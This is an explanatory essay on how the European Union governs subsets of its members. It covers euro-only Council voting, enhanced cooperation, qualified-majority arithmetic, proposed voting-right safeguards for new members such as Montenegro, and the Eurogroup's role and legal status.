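# Governing subsets inside a common institution: voting rights of non-participating members

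## What does it mean to govern a subset inside a common institution?

Some international organisations let a group of their members take on commitments that the other members do not share. The European Union (EU) is the most developed case. Of its 27 member states, 21 use the euro, and those 21 need some rules of their own, for example on fines for a government that runs an excessive deficit. They use the council of ministers, parliament and court that serve all 27 states, rather than a separate organisation. There must therefore be a rule on whether ministers from the other six states may attend, speak or vote when the council considers a euro-only matter.

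A common institution is an organisation whose council, assembly, secretariat or court serves all its members. A subset regime is a set of rules, a programme or a fund inside that organisation that binds only some of them. The members it binds are participants, and the others are non-participants, or outsiders. A state can be a participant in one regime and an outsider in another. Sweden, for example, takes part in the EU's unitary patent but not the euro, and Spain does the reverse.

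An outsider may keep or lose more than a vote. A seat on a council normally carries four rights: to attend, which includes seeing the papers; to speak, which includes proposing changes and trying to persuade others; to vote for or against a decision; and to block one, alone or with a few others. A member may be able to vote but not block, as in a large body that decides by simple majority, where no member can stop a decision alone.

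The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) separates these rights quite clearly. Its Article 20 covers enhanced cooperation, a last-resort procedure by which at least nine member states adopt EU law that binds only themselves. Every member of the Council may join in the deliberations, but only the participating states vote. This is the standard form of participants-only voting. An outsider may still have had a chance to block the cooperation, because the Council as a whole must authorise it before it can start. A vote of all members on whether a subset regime may begin, admit others or use common money is a gatekeeping vote. An outsider can have a vote on these questions even though it has none on the regime's own decisions afterwards.

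### Five states and a fund

Suppose an organisation has five member states, A to E. Three of them, A, B and C, run a joint fund that guarantees bank deposits on their territory. D and E stayed out and pay nothing into it. A proposes to double the guaranteed amount, and B agrees. C is against it because it has the largest banks and expects to pay most of the bill. D and E are also against it because they expect savers to move money out of their banks and into the better-protected ones in A, B and C.

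The proposal passes 2 to 1 if only participating states vote, and fails 2 to 3 if all five do. The states' positions are the same in both cases. Only the rule for whose votes count differs, and each version of the rule has a respectable principle behind it.

The first principle is that those bound by a rule should decide on it. A, B and C put up the money and will owe it if a bank fails, so it seems odd that two states with nothing in the fund can stop them from running it as most of them wish. Worse, D and E can help push through spending that most of the fund's members oppose. Suppose the next proposal is to use the fund to rescue a bank that lends mainly in D and E. A, D and E vote for it, and B and C vote against. It passes 3 to 2 even though two of the three states that will pay for it voted no, and few governments would join a fund on those terms.

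The second principle is that those affected by a rule should have a say in it. D and E have a legitimate objection to the higher guarantee because, if they are right about the savers, their banks will lose deposits through a decision on which they had no vote. Their choice to stay out of the fund only partly answers this objection, since they did not agree to be exposed to its effects.

Neither principle settles the matter alone. Almost any decision has some effect on outsiders, and if every effect carried a vote, no subset could govern itself, so it matters a great deal how large the effect is and who gets to judge that. "A say" may mean a vote, but it can also mean the right to attend and speak, which the EU's rule for enhanced cooperation gives outsiders. D and E also have a weaker complaint if they can join the fund whenever they like than if A, B and C can keep them out. Article 20 requires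 enhanced cooperation to stay open to all member states at any time.

C is a participant, but it does better when the outsiders vote, because their votes turn its defeat into a win. Participants may therefore disagree among themselves about who should vote. One that expects to lose a vote within the subset has good reason to argue that the question concerns the whole membership.

### The EU's institutions and how they count

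The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU legislation and checks that the member states apply it. It has one commissioner from each state. National ministers amend and adopt laws in the Council of the EU, and different ministers attend depending on the subject. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, adopts most laws jointly with the Council. All its members vote, even on laws meant only for the euro states. The Court of Justice settles what EU law means and can annul acts that break it. The European Central Bank sets interest rates for the euro area and supervises its largest banks.

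ECOFIN, the Economic and Financial Affairs Council, is the Council of the EU when the economic and finance ministers of all 27 member states meet, and it can adopt law. The Eurogroup is an informal meeting of ministers from the euro states only, and its discussions are confidential. The Council's *How the Eurogroup works* explains that the group usually meets once a month on the eve of ECOFIN, with representatives of the Commission and the European Central Bank, and may discuss in advance Council decisions that will apply only to the euro area. When the Council adopts such a decision, only the euro-area ministers vote. A Swedish finance minister is therefore normally absent when the Eurogroup discusses the decision, and can attend and speak but not vote when ECOFIN takes it up. The Eurogroup sometimes meets in an "inclusive format" with the ministers of all member states.

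The Council decides mainly by unanimity or by qualified majority. Under unanimity, each voting state can veto a proposal by voting against it, but not by abstaining. This rule applies to matters that governments guard closely, such as taxation, most foreign policy and the admission of new members. Most other laws need only a qualified majority, which is normally at least 55% of the states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority is the smallest group that can prevent such a majority. Any thirteen states can do so, because only fourteen remain, and so can a smaller group of populous states. When only participants vote, the treaties apply both percentages to the participants alone.

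Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026 and became the 21st state to do so. The membership now divides as follows.

| Use the euro (21) | Do not use the euro (6) |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain | Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Sweden |

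Of the six members outside the euro, Denmark has a treaty opt-out and may stay out for good. The other five have in principle agreed to adopt the euro once they meet the conditions, although several are in no hurry.

### Losing a vote as a sanction

A Danish minister does not vote on euro-only decisions because they do not bind Denmark, and votes as usual on everything else. The other members can also take away a state's vote as a penalty. In both cases a minister may sit at the table while others vote, but a suspended state may lose its vote on laws that apply to it in full and that it must still obey.

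The EU already has such a sanction, in Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union. The European Council, which brings together the heads of state or government, must first find unanimously that a member has seriously and persistently breached the Union's basic values. The accused state has no vote on this finding, but any other member can block it. If the finding is made, the Council may suspend some of the accused state's rights, including its vote. No state has ever lost its vote this way. Euronews (2026) noted that the requirement of unanimity proved impossible to meet in the cases against Hungary and Poland.

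With new members waiting to join, several governments have looked for a sanction that is easier to use, at least against newcomers. In June 2026 Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed that a four-fifths majority be enough to suspend a new member's voting rights. The Commission followed on 6 October with an enlargement package that included an "institutional safeguard" for future accession treaties, the treaties by which states join. *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the measures could include suspending a state's vote in the Council in the most serious cases of backsliding.

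According to EUalive's *Enlargement review* (2026), the safeguard would last fifteen years from accession. Measures under it would take effect unless the Council rejected them by qualified majority, which reverses the burden of Article 7. To block a measure, the accused government would need enough allies to form a qualified majority, currently about fifteen states with 65% of the population, instead of just one ally. The Commission attached conditions, including clear grounds, objective evidence, proportionality and judicial scrutiny.

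Earlier accession treaties also contained safeguards, but milder ones. Croatia's had three: a general economic clause, one for the internal market, and one for justice and home affairs (European Western Balkans, 2026). They allowed the EU to suspend specific rights directly related to the new member's shortcomings. For example, if a state failed to run its courts properly, other members might decline to recognise its judgments. A Council vote is a different kind of right because it covers every subject on which the Council decides.

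Montenegro, the candidate closest to joining, does not reject the idea outright. Its ambassador to the EU, as reported in Euronews' *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says* (2026), accepted guarantees against systematic backsliding if the parties agree on objective criteria before accession and assess each breach on its own facts. He opposed limiting a new member's vote in advance for a transitional period, without any breach, and warned that this could create a second-class membership. The distinction is sound, and the Commission's proposal is acceptable by that standard because the newcomer votes from the first day and loses the vote only for cause. It is still a kind of probation, however, since older members face no comparable risk.

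Corina Stratulat of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, develops that last point in a commentary that EUalive summarises. She argues that every member has the same obligations, but the means of enforcing them would depend on when the member joined. She accepts some asymmetry during a transition but thinks fifteen years is too long to count as one. She would use the time to strengthen the ordinary rules for all members, so that those rules can replace the special regime when it ends.

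The history of Article 7 broadly supports her view. Hungary and Poland both joined in May 2004. The Commission opened the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the Parliament opened it against Hungary in September 2018. A fifteen-year safeguard would have covered both dates, expiring in May 2019, while a ten-year safeguard would have expired in 2014. Hungary's government had pushed through a new constitution as early as 2011, and an easier procedure might have prompted the EU to act within ten years of accession, but backsliding can begin at any time.

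The governments have nonetheless been bargaining down the length of the period. Their representatives began discussing the clauses in late October. The New Union Post's *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026) covers the Commission's draft legal wording, set out in a non-paper, an informal document that commits nobody. By mid-November Ireland, which holds the Council's rotating presidency, had suggested ten years with a possible extension of five. Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026) reported that the states were still split over whether to suspend votes at all and what should trigger the measures. Three days later, according to Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026), the member states' ambassadors broadly backed a ten-year period, during which voting rights could be suspended, as a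 basis for Montenegro's treaty.

Despite broad backing among ambassadors, the treaty is not yet in force. Montenegro hopes to join in 2028, but every existing member must ratify the text first. Montenegro's ambassador conceded that one of his country's main reasons for accepting safeguards is that they may reassure the parliaments that have to approve its entry.

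## How does the EU count votes when only some members take part?

To let only participating members vote on some decisions, the EU needs rules for which decisions those are and for what counts as a majority in the smaller group. Most of these rules are in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), the second of the EU's two main treaties.

### Enhanced cooperation

For enhanced cooperation, Article 330 of the TFEU repeats the voting rule in Article 20(3) of the Treaty on European Union and explains how to count votes. Unanimity requires only the participants to agree, and a qualified majority follows a formula in Article 238(3). If ten states cooperate on a tax, for example, any of them can veto a proposal, but the other seventeen member states cannot.

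The EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine is a recent case. *EU Foreign Policy via Enhanced Cooperation* (Bissinger, Kreilinger and Lewander, 2026) explains that the EU borrows the money on the markets, backed by the 24 member states other than Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia. Ukraine repays the loan only if Russia pays reparations. Otherwise the risk ultimately falls on the 24, although the EU keeps the right to use frozen Russian assets for repayment. The 24 asked to use enhanced cooperation in a *Joint letter to the European Commission* (2025), and the Council voted on the loan regulation on 24 February 2026 (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026). Hungary's minister could argue against the regulation at that meeting but could not vote on it, which is easy to defend when Hungary bears none of the risk.

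The separation of debate from voting goes back to the Treaty of Amsterdam, signed in 1997, which created "closer cooperation", the forerunner of enhanced cooperation. Article 44 in EUR-Lex's *Treaty on European Union (consolidated version)* (1997) let all members of the Council take part in deliberations, but only those from participating states could take part in adopting decisions. Governments had used a different model at Maastricht in 1992, when Britain refused to join a common social policy and a protocol excluded British ministers from both the deliberations and the vote. The Maastricht treaty had also introduced another part of today's system by suspending the votes of states outside the future single currency on certain monetary decisions.

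Letting non-participating members take part in the discussions makes sense because enhanced cooperation must stay open to them, so they may one day have to apply the rules. They are also well placed to point out effects on their own territory that the participants have missed. The drawback is that participants have to negotiate in front of governments that will not share the costs.

The Amsterdam text also required a subset to reach the same proportion of its own members' votes as the whole Council needed for a qualified majority. Each state then had a fixed number of votes, from two for Luxembourg to ten for Germany and the other largest members, and a qualified majority in the whole Council took 62 of the 87 votes, about 71%. A transitional rule in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* kept the weighted votes until 31 October 2014 and also required the same proportion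 of states. The present test, based on the number of states and their population, replaced the weighted votes the next day.

### Decisions reserved for the euro states

Enhanced cooperation requires authorisation for each project. The euro does not, because the treaty lists the decisions on which only euro states vote.

Some Council measures are made specifically for the states that use the euro, and only ministers from those states vote on them. Under Article 136 TFEU, the Council can tighten the coordination and surveillance of these states' budgets and set economic policy guidelines for them. Under Article 138, it can adopt common positions for international financial institutions, such as the International Monetary Fund, and arrange for the euro states to have a single representation there.

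Article 139 approaches the matter from the outsiders' side. In the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, a state that has not yet met the conditions for the euro is a "Member State with a derogation". That covers every state outside the euro except Denmark, whose opt-out puts it on much the same footing. Article 139(2) lists the provisions that do not apply to these states, which cover:

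- fines and other coercive measures against excessive deficits;
- the central banks' monetary policy tasks, the issue of the euro and measures governing its use;
- legal acts of the European Central Bank (ECB) and appointments to its Executive Board;
- monetary agreements and other measures on the exchange rate;
- the parts of the EU's economic policy guidelines that concern the euro area generally;
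- common positions and joint representation in international financial institutions.

Article 139(4) then suspends the outsiders' votes whenever the Council adopts a measure under one of these provisions. It also suspends them for two kinds of decision under provisions that do apply to outsiders: recommendations or warnings to a euro state about its economic policy, and decisions about a euro state in the excessive deficit procedure, which the EU uses against governments that borrow too much.

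France's minister votes on whether Romania has an excessive deficit, but Romania's minister does not vote on whether France has one. The deficit limits apply to both countries, so the usual justification for participants-only voting, that only participants are bound, does not fully explain this imbalance. A better argument is that a French deficit can endanger a currency Romania does not use and lead to fines Romania would never face. That explains why Romania should not vote on France's deficit, but it is a weaker reason for France to vote on Romania's.

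### The formula

Article 238(3) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) counts only the participating states. A Commission proposal needs the usual 55% of those states, representing 65% of their population.

The threshold for states rises to 72% when the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, while the population threshold stays at 65%. The higher threshold makes some sense, since the Commission is supposed to look after the whole Union's interests and has not vetted such a proposal. Enhanced cooperation can involve either the 55% or the 72% threshold. For Council votes on euro matters, Articles 136, 138 and 139 refer only to the 55% threshold.

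The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* explains that a state that does not participate is left out of the calculation entirely, whereas an abstention counts as a vote against. If the six non-euro states stayed in the total and abstained on euro-area decisions, the euro states would still need 65% of the whole EU's population, which is about 82% of their own. Germany has 23% of the euro area's population and France 19%, so either could block any proposal alone.

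Article 238(3) also limits blocking by a few large states by requiring a minimum number of states in a blocking minority. This minimum is one more than the smallest number of participating states that could together hold more than 35% of the participants' population. If fewer states oppose a proposal, it passes even when its supporters represent less than 65% of that population. In a normal vote of all 27 members, the minimum is fixed at four.

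In its explanation of this rule, the Council mistakenly calculates the 35% from the population of the whole EU. The treaty uses the population of the participating states, as do the calculations below.

### The same rule with 27, 24 and 21 voters

The Council updates the population figures every year. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) contains the figures for 2026, which give the following results for votes by the full Council, the 24 states behind the Ukraine loan and the 21 euro states.

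| | All 27 | Ukraine loan (24) | Euro area (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 452.2 million | 426.2 million | 358.6 million |
| States needed at 55% | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| States needed at 72% | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Population needed at 65% | 293.9 million | 277.1 million | 233.1 million |
| States that can always block a 55% vote | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Minimum size of a blocking minority based on population | 4 | 3 | 3 |
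| Germany's share of population | 18.47% | 19.59% | 23.28% |
| Luxembourg's share of population | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.19% |

The required number of states always rounds up. The euro area has 21 members, and 55% of 21 is 11.55, so twelve states must vote in favour. Eleven were exactly enough when it had 20 members, before Bulgaria joined in January 2026.

Between the first column and the last, the population shares of Germany and Luxembourg both grow by about a quarter. Germany's share rises by almost five percentage points, which brings it much closer to the 35% that can block a decision, while Luxembourg's rises by only 0.04 points, which will hardly ever matter. Small states do gain in the count of states, where each has one vote in 21 instead of one in 27. The ten smallest euro states can together block an ordinary decision, although they have only 7% of the euro area's population.

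The largest states gain more. Germany, France, Italy and Spain have 58% of the EU's population, so in the full Council they need allies to reach 65%. Within the euro area they have 73% and pass the population test by themselves. They still need eight more states to reach twelve, but they can pick the eight that are easiest to persuade.

Some coalitions can block a decision only in the smaller group. Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece might well resist a stricter budget rule together. They have 129.9 million inhabitants, or 36.2% of the euro area's population, so they can block a measure on which only the euro states vote. In a vote of all 27 members, the same four have 28.7% of the population and would need allies with another 28 million people. Poland alone would be enough, but it has no vote on euro-only measures. Excluding non-participants can therefore make a decision either harder or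 easier to adopt, depending on how they would have voted.

Germany and France together have 42.4% of the euro area's population, but they cannot block a proposal alone because the minimum number of opponents is three. Any third state is enough, even Luxembourg. Among the 24 states behind the Ukraine loan, the two have 35.7% of the population, and the minimum is again three. That share is only about three million people above 35%. If it fell below 35% in a later update, it would take three states to pass that mark, and the minimum would rise to four.

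The 72% threshold applies, for example, to appointments to the ECB's Executive Board. The European Council makes these appointments, but only the leaders of euro states vote. At least 16 of the 21 must agree, and they must represent at least 65% of the euro area's population, according to the Council of the EU's *Appointment of the European Central Bank executive board*. Any six euro states can therefore block a candidate, whereas it takes ten to be sure of blocking an ordinary euro measure. Boris Vujčić became the bank's vice-president under this rule in 2026.

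### Euro matters on which all 27 vote

The lists in Articles 136 to 139 leave out some decisions that matter to the euro area, most importantly those on financial services law. Rules on bank capital, insurance or securities trading apply throughout the EU's single market, so all 27 ministers vote on them, even though most of the largest banks they cover are in the euro area.

Member states outside the euro also vote on the ECB's role in supervising banks. Article 139(2) excludes them from most of Article 127, which covers the ECB's tasks, but not from its sixth paragraph, which lets the Council give the ECB tasks in banking supervision by unanimous vote. Sweden therefore has a veto over new supervisory powers for the ECB, although the ECB does not supervise Swedish banks. When the Council used this power in 2013 to make the ECB a bank supervisor, any member state outside the euro could have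 blocked the decision.

All 27 members also vote on changes to the protocol that contains the EU's deficit and debt limits. Article 126(14) requires unanimity for such changes, and Article 136 expressly bars the euro states from using that procedure on their own, so they can tighten surveillance among themselves but cannot change the common limits. All members vote on economic policy guidelines addressed to the whole Union, but only the euro states vote on the parts about the euro area.

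Admitting a new member to the euro requires a vote of the euro states and a vote of the whole Council. Under Article 140(2) in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the Commission first proposes that a country join. The euro states then have six months to make a recommendation, by a qualified majority of their own number. The Council consults the European Parliament, the European Council discusses the case, and then all members of the Council decide. They cannot act before they have the euro states' recommendation, but the article does not require them to follow it.

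Both groups have good reason to vote on whether a country joins the euro. The existing euro states will share a currency and its risks with any new member. The others have an interest in seeing the conditions for joining interpreted consistently, since most of them must one day meet the same conditions. It makes sense for the euro states to vote first, but there seems to be little reason for them to be the only ones who vote.

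Bulgaria went through this procedure in the summer of 2025. The news agency BTA's *Eurogroup Recommends that Bulgaria Introduce the Euro on Jan 1, 2026* (2025) reported that the recommendation would go to ECOFIN on 20 June for a vote of the euro states. There were 20 euro states at the time, so eleven with 65% of the 20 states' combined population were enough. The final decision, the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1407* (2025), followed on 8 July and needed a majority of the full Council. Stephanie Lose signed it on the Council's behalf, although her country, Denmark, does not use the euro. She was Denmark's minister for economic affairs, according to the Council of the EU's (2025) account of the meeting.

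Article 140(3) requires the euro states and the joining country to agree unanimously on the rate at which the country's old currency converts into euros. Bulgaria therefore had a veto over the conversion rate for its currency, the lev, almost six months before it adopted the euro, while Denmark and the five other members staying outside the euro had no vote.

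## Why do euro ministers agree in the Eurogroup but vote in ECOFIN?

Euro-area ministers often settle a matter among themselves in the Eurogroup the evening before they vote on it in ECOFIN. They still have to vote in ECOFIN because only the Council can adopt law.

### Two decisions from early 2026

Each year the Council recommends an economic policy for the euro area. The Council of the EU (2026) describes it as guidance for the euro states and a tool for setting the Eurogroup's agenda. According to a note from the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission sent its draft of the 2026 recommendation on 28 November 2025. The Economic and Financial Committee, a group of senior officials, then prepared the Council's version, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 10 February 2026.

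The Eurogroup took up the draft recommendation on 16 February. Its president, the Greek finance minister Kyriakos Pierrakakis (2026), called it a short item in *Remarks by Kyriakos Pierrakakis following the Eurogroup meeting of 16 February 2026* and announced that ministers had agreed on the draft. The item was probably short because officials had done most of the bargaining beforehand. ECOFIN approved the recommendation the next day, according to Chronicle.lu's *Minister Roth Urges Stronger International Dialogue at EU Meetings*. Only the euro states had a vote.

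The ministers had more say in choosing a new vice-president for the ECB. The Eurogroup opened the selection on 11 December 2025 and received six candidates, from Croatia, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Portugal. On 19 January the ministers picked Boris Vujčić, the governor of Croatia's central bank. Agence Europe reported the choice as final under the headline *Eurogroup elects Croatian Boris Vujčić as Vice-President of Frankfurt-based monetary institute*, and Pierrakakis planned to inform ECOFIN the next day.

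The ministers' choice of Vujčić had no legal effect. The Council of the EU's *Appointment of the Vice-President of the European Central Bank* (2026) lists the formal steps that followed. The Council adopted a recommendation in his favour on 26 January. The European Council then consulted the ECB's Governing Council and the European Parliament, which gave its opinion on 10 March. The leaders of the euro states could appoint him only after these consultations.

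A minister who had preferred another candidate on 19 January was free to vote against Vujčić a week later. Pitruzzella (2020), in *Council v K. Chrysostomides & Co. and Others*, stresses that ministers may depart from a Eurogroup agreement whenever they act in a body that can take decisions, and that the group cannot penalise them for it. Its agreements therefore hold only if they rest on a real consensus. They usually hold because the ministers who make an agreement also vote on it, and they will need each other's support again the next month.

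### A French idea and a British objection

France wanted the finance ministers of the future euro area to have their own forum, as a political counterpart to the new central bank. Germany was wary of anything that might put pressure on the bank, but it accepted an informal group. Britain, which did not plan to join the euro at its launch, objected to a body that would discuss Europe's economy without it.

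The heads of state and government settled the dispute in Luxembourg in December 1997. Their resolution allowed the euro ministers to "meet informally among themselves" to discuss their shared responsibilities for the currency. In return, the leaders assured the states outside the euro that ministers of all member states would discuss matters of common interest and that ECOFIN would take every decision.

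The Eurogroup first met on 4 June 1998. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency also chaired the group, unless it was outside the euro, in which case the next euro state in line took the chair. Britain held the presidency that June, so Austria chaired the first meeting. In 2004 the ministers replaced this rotation with a president serving a two-year term.

For its first eleven years the Eurogroup had no basis in the treaties. The Treaty of Lisbon gave it one in December 2009, through Article 137 TFEU and the short Protocol 14 (reproduced in full in Feddersen 2023, *Accountability in EMU's Intergovernmental Sphere*). Under the protocol, the ministers "shall meet informally" when necessary and elect a president for two and a half years by a majority of the euro states. The Commission must take part. The ECB must be invited but may decline, so it can stay away if attending would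 compromise its independence, though in practice it always attends.

The protocol's preamble presents the arrangement as temporary, "pending the euro becoming the currency of all Member States of the Union". Feddersen points out that the Eurogroup exists only because some states stayed out of the euro. If all of them had joined at once, ECOFIN would have been the obvious place for the same discussions.

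In the convention whose work led to the Lisbon reforms, France and Germany took up a more ambitious Commission proposal for a "Euro-ECOFIN" Council, made up only of euro states and able to take decisions. This would have let ministers debate and vote in one meeting, but it would also have split the Council in two and excluded non-euro states when it adopted euro-area measures. The two-stage arrangement lets euro states discuss matters privately and leaves non-euro states a seat where the Council makes law, although that seat gives them less influence if the euro states have already decided.

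### When the outsiders attend

Ministers from countries outside the euro take part when the Eurogroup meets in its inclusive format. Diane Fromage, in a chapter of Fromage and de Witte's *Recent Evolutions in the Economic and Monetary Union* (2019), dates the practice to May 2018 and counts 19 such meetings among the Eurogroup's 79 between 2014 and 2019. From September 2018 every Eurogroup meeting either was inclusive or had an inclusive session alongside it. The format left out Britain, which was then negotiating its departure, so the other 27 governments could discuss reforms without it.

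Since Britain left in January 2020, the inclusive format has had the same membership as ECOFIN. Ministers use it mainly for subjects beyond the currency, such as banking union, capital markets and, in the spring of 2020, the economic response to the pandemic. It differs from an ECOFIN meeting in that the Eurogroup's president chairs it, ministers adopt nothing, and the Council's transparency rules do not apply.

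The inclusive format's legal basis is doubtful, because Article 137 and Protocol 14 provide only for meetings of euro-area ministers. Fromage would reserve the format for cases that require all 27 member states and continue the euro-only meetings regardless, since the Eurogroup exists to coordinate euro states. The legal objection seems minor, because ministers don't need a treaty article to talk to each other. It is more troubling that 27 governments can use the format to prepare EU law out of public view.

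### What informality buys and what it costs

Pitruzzella put attendance at Eurogroup meetings at about 40, against more than 150 at some ECOFIN meetings. Ministers may bring one other person but may not send a deputy minister in their place. In a group this small, a minister can admit that next year's budget is in trouble. Doing so in front of 150 people would be risky, and a leak could raise the country's borrowing costs. The ECB's president can also discuss governments' economic policy at these meetings without appearing to take instructions from them.

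Informality can also speed up decisions. The selection of Vujčić took less than six weeks, over Christmas, and Pierrakakis credited the "maturity" of the process. But a group that works by consensus is quick only when its members already nearly agree. In the Eurogroup, the others cannot outvote a minister who holds out, so they must either wait or take the matter to the Council.

The public record of Eurogroup decisions is less detailed than that of ECOFIN's, as two meetings in January 2026 show. The Eurogroup chose Vujčić on 19 January, and ECOFIN met the next day. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) of the ECOFIN meeting give the legal basis of each act adopted, including the measures against Finland for its excessive deficit. They also record that Bulgaria abstained on a change to the EU's Brexit compensation fund, and give its reason, an unpaid claim for €882,158.92. The Eurogroup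 has published annotated agendas and summaries of its discussions only since February 2016, and these do not show which minister backed which candidate for one of the most powerful jobs in European finance.

In 2017 the European Parliament called for more transparency, and the Eurogroup set up an online register of documents. Dobre (2025), in *The Eurogroup in the Shadow of the (European) Rule of Law*, finds these documents too generic for meaningful democratic scrutiny. The Eurogroup's president regularly appears before the Parliament but has no duty to do so.

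Each Eurogroup minister is accountable to a national parliament, but no parliament can hold the group as a whole to account, and a small country's parliament may have little room to refuse what the group has agreed. In March 2013 the Cypriot parliament rejected a condition of the country's rescue, a tax on all bank deposits, including insured ones. The banks stayed shut for ten days while it debated. With no other source of money in sight, it then passed a revised plan that spared insured deposits but imposed heavy losses on larger ones.

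### Can depositors sue the Eurogroup?

Two Cypriot banks, Bank of Cyprus and Laiki, had invested heavily in Greek government bonds and suffered large losses when Greece restructured its debt. On 25 March 2013 the Eurogroup announced an agreement on the main elements of a rescue. Cyprus needed €17 billion. The European Stability Mechanism, a separate treaty body run by the same ministers, offered about €9 billion, and the International Monetary Fund offered about €1 billion. The other €7 billion came from within Cyprus, largely at the expense of the two banks' shareholders, bondholders and uninsured depositors, some of whom went to court.

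The claimants could not ask the EU's courts to annul the Eurogroup's statement, because the Court of Justice had ruled that out in *Mallis* (2016). They instead sought damages under Article 340 TFEU, which makes the Union liable for harm caused by its "institutions". The courts read that word to include other bodies that the treaties established to pursue the Union's objectives.

In 2018 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, held that the Eurogroup was a body whose conduct could make the Union liable, because the treaties provide for its existence, membership and functions. The court reasoned that governments could otherwise avoid this liability by setting up bodies within the EU legal system. The claimants still lost, because they had not shown a sufficiently serious breach of their rights. The Council appealed to have the finding about the Eurogroup overturned.

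Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, an independent member of the Court who proposed a ruling to the judges in the appeal, relied partly on the wording of the treaties. Where they reserve a Council vote to the euro states, they refer to "members of the Council" representing those states, whereas Protocol 14 refers to "the Ministers of the Member States". On his reading, a finance minister acts for a national government in the Eurogroup and as part of an EU institution in ECOFIN the next day.

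He also concluded from the group's history that the Lisbon Treaty had recognised an existing forum without turning it into an EU body. Keeping it outside the EU's structure protected the Council's central role and the ECB's independence. He did not think claimants would lose much, because a Eurogroup agreement has no effect until another body carries it out, and claimants can sue that body if it is an EU institution. The Eurogroup has no legal personality, so the Union would pay any damages in either case.

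The Court of Justice's *Judgment in Joined Cases C-597/18 P Council v K. Chrysostomides & Co* (16 December 2020) describes the Eurogroup as an intergovernmental body with no competence of its own and no power to punish members that ignore its agreements. Claimants must sue the Council, the Commission or the ECB over what those institutions do to implement an agreement. They can also sue the Commission for failing to check that the agreement complies with EU law.

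These substitutes are hard for claimants to use. In the same judgment, the Court found that the Council decision implementing the rescue had left Cyprus significant discretion over how to convert deposits into bank shares. That makes it hard to blame the Council for the result, so responsibility passes from the Eurogroup to the Council and then to the government that had to ask for help. Pitruzzella himself expected the Commission to be liable only in exceptional circumstances, and he noted that it cannot block a Eurogroup agreement. A claimant would also have to show what the Commission did or failed to do in a confidential meeting. These obstacles did not change the outcome for the Cypriot depositors, because the Court did not consider the measures a disproportionate interference with their property.

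Dobre argues that the Court should have treated the Eurogroup as an institution, at least for claims under Article 340. The treaties mention it by name, and the euro depends on the coordination it provides. She concedes that it may not rank equally with the other institutions, since its formal role is to prepare the summits of euro-area leaders. Her best argument, which answers the Court's point about punishment, is that the Eurogroup did not need a power to punish Cyprus, because the Cypriot economy would have collapsed if Cyprus had rejected its terms. She also doubts that the ECB's independence requires the group to be informal.

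She is right about the pressure on Cyprus, and her remedy is modest, as it would give the Eurogroup no power to make law. However, damages under Article 340 come out of the Union's common budget, so Swedish and Polish taxpayers would help pay for an agreement their ministers had no part in. The same can happen when the Council adopts a euro-only measure, but non-euro ministers can at least attend and object there.

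### Should the Eurogroup be abolished?

Fernández Álvarez, a Spanish socialist in the European Parliament, argues in *The Eurogroup must be dissolved* (2025) that the group should be abolished. He accepts that it once made sense, when only 12 of the 25 member states used the euro after the 2004 enlargement. Now 21 of 27 do, and all the others except Denmark are obliged to join. Every decision the Eurogroup prepares must go through ECOFIN anyway, so he sees no reason to keep a parallel structure. He also blames its search for consensus for lowest-common-denominator agreements.

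He adds that other policies also affect some states far more than others, but those states have no separate body. Coastal states, for example, have no council of their own for fisheries. That comparison is not very convincing, because landlocked states also vote on fisheries law, but the treaties reserve some euro decisions to the euro states. The Schengen area of passport-free travel is a better example. Ireland has no vote on Schengen measures in which it does not take part, and the participating states still handle those measures in the ordinary Council of interior ministers.

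The euro states still have business that other member states do not share. They examine one another's draft budgets, choose the ECB's leadership and run a rescue fund. In a letter of March 2026, the Eurogroup (2026) reported a discussion of the euro's role as an international currency and offered to keep helping other member states prepare to join. Dobre expects the Eurogroup to become more important, partly because of the euro's international role and partly because governments are again under pressure to control their debts.

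Abolishing the Eurogroup would also be unlikely to stop its ministers from meeting. They met for eleven years without a treaty basis and could do so again, without having to include the Commission or publish an agenda. A fuller public record, perhaps released after a delay to protect candid discussion, would address more of the Eurogroup's problems than abolition would. If every member state adopted the euro, the group would have the same members as ECOFIN and little reason to exist, but Denmark's opt-out means this may never happen.

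## Do states outside the euro lose influence over decisions that affect them?

Governments outside the euro worry that the votes they do have will have little effect; they seldom complain about having no vote on a euro state's deficit. All 27 ministers decide on bank capital rules and securities markets, so Poland's minister can vote against a proposal on either. But that vote has little effect if the euro states have already agreed on a position in the Eurogroup and keep to it in ECOFIN. Diplomats call it caucusing when a subset agrees on a common position before the whole membership votes.

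### What the euro states could do if they agreed

A qualified majority of the full Council requires at least 15 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. The 21 euro states have 79.3% of the population, so if they vote together, they meet both requirements with six states and 64.7 million people to spare.

The six states outside the euro have 93.6 million inhabitants, well over a third of them in Poland. They cannot block a proposal on their own, but it fails if Germany (over 83 million people) or France (nearly 69 million) joins all six in opposing it. No other single euro state would be enough, though Italy and the Netherlands together would be.

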